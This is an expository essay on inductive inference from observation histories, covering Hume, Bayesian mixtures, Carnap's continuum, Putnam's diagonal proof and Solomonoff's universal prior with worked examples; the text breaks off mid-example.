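# Induction from observation histories: Solomonoff induction, AIXI and how the problem differs from machine learning

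## The problem: forming beliefs about a world from a record of observations

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A doctor reasons inductively when she expects a drug that has helped a hundred patients to help the next one. So does an astronomer who fits an orbit to past sightings of a comet and uses it to predict where the comet will appear. Unlike deduction, induction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, because its conclusions go beyond what the premises contain.

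In the twentieth century, philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists tried to turn induction into a single procedure for calculating probabilities from any record of data. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff made the most general attempt. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he treated induction as the extrapolation of one very long sequence of symbols that contains all the available information, and argued that almost all problems of induction, perhaps all, fit this form. Marcus Hutter later added a rule for choosing actions, and the result, AIXI, is a mathematical description of an agent that learns and acts in an unknown world. No computer can carry out either scheme exactly, but researchers use both as ideals to work out what perfect learning from experience would look like and how far real learners fall short.

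An agent receives a single sequence of data, one item at a time. At each point it must assign probabilities to the next item and to the possible sources of the whole sequence. It cannot check its guesses on a second, independent run of the same world, and later data may not resemble earlier data. Much of statistics and machine learning makes the problem easier by assuming that the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), so that every data point is a separate draw from one fixed distribution.

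Many problems can be written as predicting the next item in a single sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) shows how to rewrite the standard tasks of machine learning this way. Classifying a new photograph, for instance, becomes predicting the next item in a sequence that alternates photographs with their labels and ends with the new photograph. Rewriting a problem this way does not make it easier. Stock prices already come as a sequence, and they are still very hard to predict.

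### Hume's problem

However long a record of observations is, logic alone does not determine what comes next. The philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this problem in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. He asked what reasoning leads from the fact that bread has nourished people in the past to the conclusion that another loaf of similar colour and texture will nourish them tomorrow.

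Hume recognized two kinds of argument and found that neither could justify the assumption that the future will resemble the past. A demonstrative argument, like those in geometry, would have to show that the opposite conclusion contradicts itself. But anyone can conceive without contradiction that the sun will not rise, or that something will fall from the clouds that looks like snow and tastes of salt. A probable argument relies on experience, and every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using one to defend that assumption is "going in a circle". Hume did not dispute that people draw conclusions about the future from experience. The difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* puts it, is to find the foundation of the inference.

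The formal theories do not refute Hume, but they make the assumption about the future explicit, as the probabilities an agent holds before any data arrive (its prior). Every agent needs a prior. Rob Bensinger's essay *Building Phenomenological Bridges* compares an agent without one to a calculator left free to do mathematics in any way at all, since neither has a reasonable default to fall back on and neither works.

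### Percepts, histories and environments

An agent is anything that acts in an environment, such as a person, a dog or a computer program. A percept is one unit of its input. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* (artint.info) describes a household agent that buys toilet paper. Each day its percept is a pair of numbers, the current price and the amount in stock, and its action is the number of rolls it orders. The agent's history is the ordered record of everything it has observed and done so far. A real agent has access only to the part of its history that it has stored in memory, but in theories of universal induction every prediction can depend on the complete history.

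An environment is whatever produces the percepts. Mathematically, it is a function that takes the history and returns a probability distribution over the next percept. Rathmanner and Hutter give the examples of a fair coin and a deck of cards in a fixed order. The coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads after any run of tosses, while the cards already dealt from the deck determine the next one with certainty. Both count as environments, and the definition doesn't require any mechanism behind the probabilities. Under this definition, a complete hypothesis about the world is the same kind of object as an environment, so this literature uses the two words almost interchangeably.

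When the agent acts, its actions enter the history as well. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the current definitions for agents like AIXI. Each percept consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the history alternates actions with percepts, and the environment maps the history and the latest action to probabilities for the next percept. An agent that only predicts doesn't need these definitions, because its history is just a string of percepts.

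A prediction is the agent's own probability distribution over the next percept. "World model" is a looser term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds its meaning still ambiguous, with uses ranging from predictive models of a system's dynamics to video generators and learned simulators. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses the term for an approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In universal induction, the world model is a weighted collection of candidate environments, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI's planning in these terms.

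An agent can predict its percepts well without knowing what produces them. In Bensinger's essay, an imaginary agent called Cai receives sixteen patches of cyan, yellow and magenta, and takes them for sensations caused by the neighbouring tiles of a three-by-three grid, with Cai itself in the middle. Two hypotheses fit all sixteen. On the first, a tile in a given state always looks the same to Cai, and the tiles change by a law with several exceptions. On the second, the tiles obey one simple law, and the exception is in Cai's senses, because a grey tile to the north looks the same as a black one. The two hypotheses describe different grids and predict different future colours, so more data could decide between them. Other pairs of hypotheses might agree about every percept, and then no record could decide between them. This doesn't trouble Rathmanner and Hutter, who argue that good decisions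 need only good predictions. That seems right for an agent whose goals concern its own percepts, but an agent with goals for the tiles would have to care which grid is real.

### Computable rules

The hypotheses in this field are nearly always rules that a computer could follow. Alan Turing made this notion exact in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. At any moment the machine is in one of finitely many states. Its state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol it prints, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

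Turing's first example was a machine that prints 010101... forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a two-state version. In the first state, the machine prints 0, moves right and enters the second state. In the second, it prints 1, moves right and returns to the first.

A sequence is computable if some machine of this kind prints its digits one after another and never stalls. A hypothesis that involves chance is computable if a machine can calculate, from the history, the probability of each possible next percept. For example, the hypothesis that each percept is a fair coin flip is computable, because the probability of each result is always 1/2.

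The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so a computable rule may be impractical to run. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever any fixed procedure can compute. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the computable rules cover essentially every environment that science deals with, provided the machine can use a source of random bits where quantum mechanics calls for one. Turing also showed how to encode each table of instructions as a whole number, so the computable sequences, though infinite in number, can be put in a single numbered list.

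### Bayes' rule and the mixture

An agent whose percepts are single bits might consider three hypotheses about how the bits are generated. It assigns prior probability 1/2 to a fair coin, 1/4 to strict alternation starting with 0, and 1/4 to an endless run of zeros. These three hypotheses form the agent's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives positive prior probability.

Bayes' rule tells the agent how to revise these numbers when a record x comes in. For each hypothesis H,

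P(H | x) = P(x | H) × P(H) / P(x).

P(H) is the prior, and P(x | H) is the probability of the record x if H is true. P(x) is the sum of P(x | H) × P(H) over all hypotheses. Dividing by P(x) makes the new probabilities, called posteriors, add up to one.

Suppose the first four bits are 0101. The coin gives this record probability 1/16, which multiplied by its prior of 1/2 is 1/32. Alternation gives it probability 1, which multiplied by its prior of 1/4 is 8/32. The run of zeros gives it probability 0. These products sum to 9/32, and dividing each by that sum gives posteriors of 1/9 for the coin, 8/9 for alternation and 0 for the zeros.

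To predict the fifth bit, the agent averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities, rather than using only the most probable hypothesis. This average is called the mixture. The coin hypothesis gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2 and the alternation hypothesis gives it 1, so the mixture gives it 1/9 × 1/2 + 8/9 × 1 = 17/18. The table shows the agent's progress from the start.

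| Record so far | Fair coin | Alternation | All zeros | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 010 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/10 |
| 0101 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 0 | 17/18 |

The second bit permanently rules out the all-zeros hypothesis. Nothing in the record contradicts the coin hypothesis, but it still becomes less probable because it assigned a probability of only 1/16 to each four-bit string, while the alternation hypothesis assigned a probability of 1 to the string that was observed.

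If alternation really is the rule, the agent soon predicts almost perfectly. Rathmanner and Hutter state that, in any environment without chance, the probabilities the mixture gives to the wrong next percept add up to at most ln(1/w) over the infinite future, where w is the prior of the true hypothesis. Here w is 1/4, so the bound is about 1.39. The actual sum is about 1.13, most of it from the first two bits. A similar bound holds on average when the true environment involves chance. Both bounds require w to be greater than zero.

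### When the true rule is missing

Now suppose the true rule repeats the block 01011 forever. The first four bits are the same as before, so the agent again assigns alternation a posterior probability of 8/9. The fifth bit is 1, which has probability 0 under alternation. The posterior for alternation therefore drops to 0, and the posterior for the coin, the only hypothesis left, rises to 1.

The agent will now believe in a fair coin forever. Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis's probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stays zero. The coin hypothesis gives every finite string a positive probability and has no remaining rival, so no later record can count against it. Even if the block repeats a million times, the agent will still put the chance that the next symbol is 0 at 1/2. Yet the pattern is simple enough for a Turing machine with five states to print, only three more than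 alternation needs.

The example does not satisfy realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that game theorists call this property a "grain of truth" in the prior, although it is much harder to ensure in games, where the agents must predict one another.

Bayesian learning keeps one guarantee without realizability. The mixture always gives a record at least the probability that any single hypothesis gives it, multiplied by that hypothesis's prior. In the example the coin's prior is 1/2, so the agent always gives the data at least half the probability that an agent certain of the coin hypothesis from the start would have given them. This protects the agent only relative to the hypotheses on its list, and here the best remaining hypothesis is a coin. Demski and Garrabrant add that the guarantee covers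 predictions and little else. Without realizability the posterior may oscillate forever, and the agent's estimates of hidden quantities or causal structure may be badly wrong.

Adding the missing rule to the list solves the problem, even if its prior is small. If the repeated block gets a prior of 1/100, taken from the coin's share, its posterior is already about 40 per cent after five bits and about 95 per cent after ten. But we could add the rule only because we already knew it. An agent that starts in ignorance would need a list that contained the true rule whatever it turned out to be, and there are limits to how long the list can usefully be. The priors must add up to one, so each new hypothesis reduces the prior left for the others, and by the bound above, a smaller prior on the truth allows more error before the agent learns it. Rathmanner and Hutter generally advise choosing the smallest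 class that contains the truth, but they concede that for an agent that might find itself in any world, hardly any hypothesis could safely be left out. The class also cannot give every infinite sequence of bits a positive prior, because there are more such sequences than there are whole numbers.

Giving every candidate the same prior doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an agent gives the same prior to every string of a thousand bits. After 0101, exactly half of the strings that still fit continue with 0 and half with 1, and the same is true after any other record. The agent therefore always treats the next bit as a fair coin flip and never learns anything from the record. With an infinite list of candidates, equal positive priors are impossible because they would add up to more than one, so some candidates must have higher priors than others.

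Rathmanner and Hutter trace two old principles for choosing between theories. Epicurus taught that one should keep every theory consistent with the data, while under Ockham's razor one should keep the simplest. Neither principle gives numerical weights, but an agent that uses Bayes' rule must decide which hypotheses to include and how much weight to give each before its first percept arrives.

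## Carnap's inductive logic and Putnam's proof against it, 1950 to 1963

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped that logic could supply the priors. He spent much of the last thirty years of his life on an inductive logic, in which the meanings of two sentences would determine how strongly one supports the other. His main book on the subject, *Logical Foundations of Probability*, came out in 1950. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no such system could both run on a computer and learn every pattern a computer can produce. The proof applies to every computable method of prediction, not only to Carnap's.

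### A logic of partial support

In deductive logic, evidence e implies a hypothesis h if h is true in every possible case in which e is true. Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945) extends this to partial implication by giving each possible case a weight. The degree of confirmation c(h, e) is the total weight of the cases in which both e and h are true, divided by the total weight of the cases in which e is true.

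Carnap distinguished degree of confirmation from statistical probability, which is a physical fact about something like a loaded die. In *Inductive Logic and Science* (1953) he pointed out that tomorrow we may see rain or no rain, but never "a rain of probability 1/5". He concluded that a statement about degree of confirmation is a claim of logic that no observation could test.

Choosing the weights is the hard part. Carnap's cases are complete descriptions of a world in a simple formal language. If the language has a single property, a description can be written as a string of bits, with a 1 for each individual that has the property and a 0 for each that lacks it. If all strings had equal weight, the agent could not learn anything, as in the earlier example of the thousand-bit strings. Carnap instead gave equal weight to each possible number of 1s, and divided that weight equally among the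 strings with that number of 1s.

With three bits, the number of 1s can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so each number gets probability 1/4. Only 111 contains three 1s, so it gets the whole 1/4. Three strings contain two 1s, so each of them gets 1/12. If the first two bits are both 1, the only strings that still fit are 111, with probability 3/12, and 110, with probability 1/12, so the probability that the third bit is 1 is 3/4.

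The same calculation works for any length. A string of n bits with k 1s has weight k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. Adding a 1 to the end gives a string with weight (k + 1)!(n − k)!/(n + 2)!. Dividing the second weight by the first gives

P(next bit is 1) = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had derived differently. He started from a coin of unknown bias and treated every bias between 0 and 1 as equally probable. The rule is therefore the prediction of a mixture whose hypothesis class contains only coins, one for each possible bias.

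The economist John Maynard Keynes objected that the derivation contradicts itself, but his objection seems to fail. *Probability and Induction*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports his argument that the derivation begins by treating the probability of the event as unknown, with all values equally likely, and ends by putting it at 1/2 before any observation. The value 1/2 is the average of all those values, which is what a mixture should predict.

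Carnap's own, more serious complaint was that Laplace applied the rule to any property. Suppose a language has words for "red" and "round", which together distinguish four kinds of object. Before any observation, Laplace's rule gives each kind a probability of 1/2, so the four probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. Carnap gave each kind 1/4, and gave "red", which covers two of the four, 1/2.

### The continuum of inductive methods

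Carnap admitted that he could not justify equal weights for the different numbers of 1s by looking at the definition, only by its consequences. Other weightings had acceptable consequences too. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) he described a whole family of them, with one adjustable number, λ (lambda):

P(next individual has the property) = (k + λq) / (n + λ).

Here k of the n individuals observed so far have the property, and q is the probability the language assigns to the property before any observation. For a single bit, q is 1/2. The agent predicts as if it had already seen λ extra cases, a fraction q of which had the property, so it learns more slowly when λ is larger. Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule for bits. The table compares λ = 2 with λ = 10 on the record 1101.

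| Record so far | Probability that the next bit is 1, λ = 2 | Probability that the next bit is 1, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/2 = 0.50 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 6/11 ≈ 0.55 |
| 11 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 |
| 110 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 7/13 ≈ 0.54 |
| 1101 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | 8/14 ≈ 0.57 |

At λ = 0 the agent takes the observed frequency as the probability, which Carnap called the straight rule. After observing a single 1, it would be certain that the next bit is also 1. As λ grows without limit, the prediction approaches 1/2 whatever the agent observes.

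Logic alone doesn't determine a single value of λ. Carnap suggested in 1952 that a person chooses an inductive method as he chooses a tool, and changes it when it works badly, "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he later retreated from this view and wanted a more principled way to choose. But he never found a single correct value, and his later systems had more adjustable numbers.

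### What counting misses

Every method in the continuum gives a string the same probability as any rearrangement of it, a property called exchangeability. Laplace's rule, for instance, gives 1/630 to both 01010101 and 00001111. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent whose probabilities for an infinite sequence are exchangeable predicts as if the sequence came from tossing a coin of unknown bias. Such an agent can learn how often 1s occur but not any pattern in their order, such as the alternation in 01010101.

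Carnap's formula therefore treats an endless alternation of 0 and 1 like tosses of a fair coin. After 999 bits the record contains 500 zeros and 499 ones, and Laplace's rule gives the 1 that comes next a probability of 500/1001, slightly less than a half. Changing λ doesn't help, because the formula still uses only the counts and ignores the order of the bits.

Carnap defended exchangeability as a requirement of logic, on the grounds that logic should treat all individuals alike, while de Finetti saw it as an agent's judgement about a particular situation. Huttegger (2016) explains in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* that an agent that judges the situation differently can adopt a weaker symmetry, which lets each outcome depend on the one before. De Finetti's view fits observation histories better, because the order of the percepts is part of the evidence.

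One such agent might apply Laplace's rule separately to the bits that follow a 0 and the bits that follow a 1. After the same 999 bits, it has seen 499 bits that follow a 0, all of them 1s, so it gives a probability of 500/501 that the next bit is 1. But if the world repeats 0011 forever, each bit is followed equally often by a 0 and a 1, and this agent again gives each a probability of about 1/2. Counting longer blocks would solve that problem too, but some patterns can't be captured by blocks of any fixed length. Putnam's example was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red.

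Exchangeable methods also handle general laws poorly. Under Laplace's rule, an agent that has seen n ones and no zeros gives probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) to m more ones in a row. This falls towards zero as m grows, so even after a million ones the agent gives zero probability to the law that every bit is 1. Carnap replied that a scientist needs confidence only in the next instance of a law. That is enough for most predictions, but it would be odd for a logic of science to rule out in advance every law that has no exceptions.

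### Putnam's proof

Putnam wanted to know whether some cleverer method could avoid all such failures. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the argument. Putnam set two conditions on a method that assigns probabilities to the next bit:

1. If the true sequence is computable, the method eventually learns it: from some point on, the probability it gives to the correct next bit stays above 1/2.
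2. The method is itself computable.

The second condition is the simpler form that later writers use. Putnam's original version required only that someone be able to calculate how many further confirming bits would bring the probability above 1/2. The first condition seems reasonable because scientists can apparently discover any computable pattern if they see enough of it, and the second because a method that nobody could carry out would hardly count as a method.

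No method meets both. To prove this, take any computable predictor and use it to build a sequence, one bit at a time:

1. Calculate the probability the predictor gives to 0 as the next bit.
2. If that probability is 1/2 or less, write 0. Otherwise write 1, whose probability must then be below 1/2.
3. Add the new bit to the record and go back to the first step.

A computer can carry out every step because the predictor is computable, so the resulting sequence is computable too. But the predictor gave each bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it never learns the sequence and fails the first condition. Since the construction works against any computable predictor, no predictor can satisfy both conditions.

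For some computable predictors, a computer can calculate the probabilities only to a chosen accuracy, and it may never discover whether a value is exactly 1/2. It can still write a bit whose probability is certainly below 0.6, so the predictor never approaches certainty on the sequence, even though the sequence follows a fixed rule.

Here is the construction applied to Laplace's rule.

| Record so far | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Bit written |
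|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1 |

Plain alternation defeats Laplace's rule, but the construction produces a different sequence for a different predictor. The earlier agent with three hypotheses (a fair coin, alternation and all zeros) gives a probability of 3/4 to the first bit being 0, so the construction writes 1. That rules out alternation and all zeros, leaving only the coin, and the construction writes 0 forever after. The agent could learn this sequence if it were added to its hypotheses, but the enlarged agent would be a new computable predictor, which another sequence would defeat.

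Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's method of building a sequence that differs from every sequence on a list by changing the entries along the diagonal.

### What the proof leaves open

Putnam believed the fault lay in Carnap's approach, and that ordinary science escapes it. In a 1963 radio talk he described a correct system of inductive logic as the design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine. He found it implausible that any fixed rule could lead from observations to the best prediction without the invention of theories. His alternative was the hypothetico-deductive method, in which scientists propose hypotheses one after another and always predict with the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If someone ever proposes the true hypothesis, only finitely many others were proposed before it. The false ones among them each eventually make a wrong prediction,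 and once they have all failed, the scientists use the true one.

The guarantee for Putnam's method holds only if the true hypothesis is among those proposed. Sterkenburg argues that Putnam's proof therefore gives no reason to prefer this method to Carnap's. If a computer generates the proposals, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and the sequence that defeats it is never among the proposals. If people make the proposals, the guarantee covers only what they think of. An agent that uses Bayes' rule can obtain a similar guarantee by reserving some of its prior for hypotheses that nobody has yet proposed.

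Carnap replied by weakening the first condition. He said that Putnam's difficulties did not apply to his published systems, because those systems treated individuals as unordered. For ordered sequences he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. He wrote that no physicist would take the law about prime numbers seriously.

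A computable method can satisfy the narrower condition. For example, a computer can list all the sequences that repeat a finite block forever, and a computable mixture over that list learns every one of them. The sequence that defeats this mixture is not on the list, so the narrower condition does not require the mixture to learn it. Carnap may also have been right about physics, but an agent that must be ready for any record cannot assume that the pattern in it will have a finite span. A person who saw 1s at exactly the first thousand prime positions would surely expect another at the next prime.

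The other choice is to give up the second condition. The computable hypotheses can be numbered, so a mixture can give each of them a positive prior. By the error bound for mixtures, it then learns every computable sequence. But no computer can calculate this mixture exactly, because it would first need a complete list of the machines that never stall. No computer can produce that list, since the mixture would then meet both of Putnam's conditions, which his proof rules out.

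### Reichenbach's vindication of induction

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach had earlier accepted Hume's point that the world might be too irregular for any method to succeed. He aimed to show only that induction succeeds whenever success is possible, which would mean that a person has nothing to lose by using it. Philosophers call this a vindication of induction, as opposed to a proof that its conclusions are true.

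Reichenbach defended the straight rule by arguing that if the frequency of 1s has a limit, the observed frequency must approach it by definition, and if there is no limit, no method can find one. The argument is valid, but it supports too many methods. The predictions in Carnap's continuum approach the same limit for any finite λ, so the argument gives no reason to choose the straight rule over the others. Discovering that half the bits are 1s is also a complete success by the argument's standard, even when the bits simply alternate.

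Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers a stronger version that compares a predictor with every computable predictor. This assumes that people's methods are computable, but not that the world is. Suppose the loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave it, so a probability of 1 means a loss of zero and a probability of 1/2 means a loss of one bit. On any sequence, however long, a mixture of all computable predictors loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more in total than a predictor with prior w, which is ten bits for a prior of 1/1024.

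This comes close to what Reichenbach wanted, but people could not actually use the mixture as a method. No computable predictor can replace it, because Putnam's construction builds a sequence against each one. On that sequence, the predictor loses at least one bit at every step, while a program that contains the rule for the sequence loses nothing. Solomonoff's theory weakens the demand for computability by allowing a predictor that a computer can only approximate, but Sterkenburg argues that a further diagonal proof defeats this attempt too.

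## Solomonoff's universal prior, 1964 to 1978

Ray Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he attended Carnap's courses and discussed induction with him. Gács and Vitányi (*Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, 2011) write that he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's. Solomonoff assigned weights to computer programs, whereas Carnap had assigned them to descriptions of a world in a simple formal language. Solomonoff's prior could therefore favour any pattern a program can produce, including the alternation and the prime-numbered positions that Carnap's formula missed.

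Solomonoff and the computer scientist John McCarthy came close to the idea in 1956, at the Dartmouth College summer conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy suggested that every mathematical problem can be stated as finding an input that makes a given machine produce a given output. Solomonoff objected that predicting how a sequence continues did not fit this form. McCarthy answered that anyone who saw a machine print the start of the sequence and then carry on would accept the rest as a reasonable continuation. The discussion went no further. McCarthy's answer is incomplete because many machines print the same start and then continue differently, and a predictor needs to know how much weight to give each one.

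In a 1960 report, Solomonoff proposed giving a sequence probability 2^−n if the shortest program that produces it on a general-purpose computer is n binary digits long. He published a longer version in 1964, though he wrote in the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* that it contained few rigorous results. The early versions had technical faults. For example, there are 2^n binary strings of length n, so weights of 2^−n add up to one for each length and to infinity over all lengths. Around 1970, Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, worked out the form used today.

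### A machine fed with coin flips

The definition of the universal prior uses a universal machine, a computer that can run every program. The machine reads its input from one tape, prints its output on a second and does its calculations on a third. It can only move forwards on the input and output tapes, so it can never change a bit it has printed. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, Solomonoff (1986) supplies the input by flipping a coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x.

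To calculate M(x), one looks for the inputs that lead to x. Call a string of input bits a program for x if the machine's output begins with x once it has read the whole string, but not if the last bit is missing. The coin produces any particular string of n bits with probability 2^−n. No program for x is the beginning of another, so two of them can never occur in the same series of flips, and their probabilities simply add up:

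M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|.

The sum runs over all programs p for x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. To predict, the agent divides one such sum by another:

P(next bit is 1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x).

A toy machine shows how the sum works. It is not universal, because it can do only three things.

| The input begins with | The machine prints |
|---|---|
| 0 | a copy of the input bits that follow |
| 10 | 010101... forever |
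| 11 | 000000... forever |

Two programs make this machine print 0101. One is 00101, an instruction to copy 0101, and the other is 10. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/4, so M(0101) is 9/32. For 01010 the weights are 1/64 and 1/4, so M(01010) is 17/64. Dividing 17/64 by 9/32 gives 17/18 as the probability that 0101 continues with a 0.

The earlier agent with three hypotheses got the same numbers from Bayes' rule. The copying instruction corresponds to the fair coin, since the bits it copies are coin flips, and it has weight 1/2 because it takes one bit to choose. Alternation and the run of zeros each take two bits to choose, so each has weight 1/4. Adding up programs and averaging hypotheses are therefore two ways of doing the same calculation.

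A universal machine extends this to every machine. The first bits of its input can name some other machine, in a code where no name is the beginning of another, and the universal machine then imitates the named machine on the bits that follow. The coin picks a name of n bits with probability 2^−n. So

M(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x),

where νᵢ(x) is the probability that machine number i prints x first when a coin supplies its input, and wᵢ is 2 to the minus length of its name. Sterkenburg states the general result: every prior that comes from a universal machine is also a mixture over the whole class of such hypotheses with weights a computer can calculate, and every such mixture comes from some universal machine.

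This prior gives higher probability to sequences with a pattern. Under fair coin flips, every string of a million bits has probability 2^−1,000,000, including a million 1s. But a short program can print a million 1s. If that program is 30 bits long, M gives the string a probability of at least 2^−30, or about one in a billion. A string without any regularity has no program much shorter than itself, so M gives it roughly the same probability as coin flips would.

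### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that produces x. Solomonoff introduced this measure only as a step towards his prior. Kolmogorov reached it independently a few years later while working on information and randomness, and the American mathematician Gregory Chaitin also invented it.

The shortest program contributes the largest term to M(x), and all the others together change −log₂ M(x) only slightly. If k is the complexity of x, defined here as the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, then Gács and Vitányi give −log₂ M(x) as at most k and at least about k − 2 log₂ k. For a string with complexity 1,000, M(x) is therefore at most about 2^20 times its largest term, a difference of 20 bits in 1,000.

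Very few strings can be compressed much. Only 2^(n−10) − 1 binary strings are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of length n can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

No computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Zvonkin and Levin (1970), in *The Complexity of Finite Objects and the Development of the Concepts*, credit the proof to Kolmogorov. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of every string. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is greater than a million. One million takes only 20 bits to write down, so the longer program might have a few thousand bits. Yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can produce, which is a contradiction.

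A computer can still approach the complexity from above. It runs all programs up to a little more than the length of x for a fixed number of steps, records the shortest that has printed x, and then repeats the process with more steps. The estimate falls until it reaches the true value, but nobody can tell when that has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x. Solomonoff similarly observed that however long we have searched a sequence for a regularity, we might find one if we looked for ten more minutes.

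### Programs that stop printing

Some inputs make the machine compute forever without printing another bit. Suppose the toy machine prints nothing after reading 11. The programs for 0 are then 00 and 10, which give M(0) = 1/2, and the only program for 1 is 01, which gives M(1) = 1/4. These add up to 3/4 rather than 1 because inputs that begin with 11, which have probability 1/4, produce no output.

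For an ordinary probability measure, the probabilities of the strings x0 and x1 add up to the probability of x, but for a semimeasure they may add up to less. The universal prior is a semimeasure because every universal machine stops producing output on some inputs.

This bothered Solomonoff, who wanted probabilities that add up to one. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), he divides the two values by their sum at every step, which in the toy case turns 1/2 and 1/4 into 2/3 and 1/3. He had a long technical argument about this normalization with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay. Levin preferred to leave the semimeasure unnormalized because of what a computer can list.

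Levin's framework includes the machines that stall, because a computer can list all the machines but, as Putnam's proof implies, could not list only those that never stall. Some of the resulting hypotheses therefore assign the possible next observations probabilities that add up to less than one.

It also relaxes what it means to compute a probability. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates of its value that never decrease and that converge to it. Each estimate is a lower bound, but nobody knows how far it is below the true value. M(x) is lower semicomputable because a computer can keep starting new programs, run each a little further in turn, and add 2^−|p| to its estimate whenever the output of a program p begins with x.

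Sterkenburg explains why the larger class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, has a universal element and the class of computable measures does not. A universal element is a member of a class that gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. The lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the hypotheses that machines produce from coin flips. M is a mixture of all of them, and the procedure just described shows that M is also one of them, so M is a universal element. Putnam's construction rules out a universal element among the computable measures because it defeats every computable predictor.

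That construction fails against M because its second step needs a bit whose probability is a half or less. An estimate that only rises can show that a probability exceeds a half, but it can never rule that out.

Levin reached this result through his work on randomness and complexity, not in reply to Solomonoff. He proved the matching theorem for whole numbers in his 1971 dissertation, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*. Among all semicomputable probability distributions on the whole numbers, one is the largest up to a constant factor.

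The predictions are harder to approximate than M. Each is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts rise as the computer keeps working. If the estimates are 0.02 and 0.04, the ratio is 0.5. If the estimate of M(x) then rises to 0.08, the ratio drops to 0.25, and if the estimate of M(x1) later reaches 0.06, the ratio rises to 0.75. The ratio eventually converges, but its current value gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the limit. Mathematicians call such a quantity limit-computable.

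### Dominance and the cost of ignorance

The fixed fraction in the definition of a universal element is the property called dominance, and its proof takes two lines. Let ν be any hypothesis in the mixture and w its weight. No term of the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

M(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x) ≥ w ν(x) for every string x.

The bound on losses that appeared in the discussion of Reichenbach follows from this. The loss used there, −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to each bit, is called log loss. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the ones before, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. A predictor's total loss on x is therefore just −log₂ of the probability it gives to x. Taking −log₂ of both sides of the dominance inequality gives

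loss of M on x ≤ loss of ν on x + log₂(1/w).

M's regret, which is its extra loss compared with ν, is at most minus the log of ν's prior weight.

Suppose a 20-bit string is enough to make the universal machine imitate ν. Then w is at least 2^−20, roughly one in a million, and the total regret over an endless sequence is at most 20 bits. If ν is a deterministic rule that fits the data, ν loses nothing, so M loses at most 20 bits. M loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability of a half or less, so this can happen at most 20 times. It can give the correct bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 131 times.

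For a hypothesis that involves chance, both the universal prior and the hypothesis keep incurring losses, but the difference between their total losses stays bounded. For example, let ν be the hypothesis that a coin lands 1 nine times out of ten, again with a 20-bit program, and suppose nine-tenths of the bits in the record are 1s.

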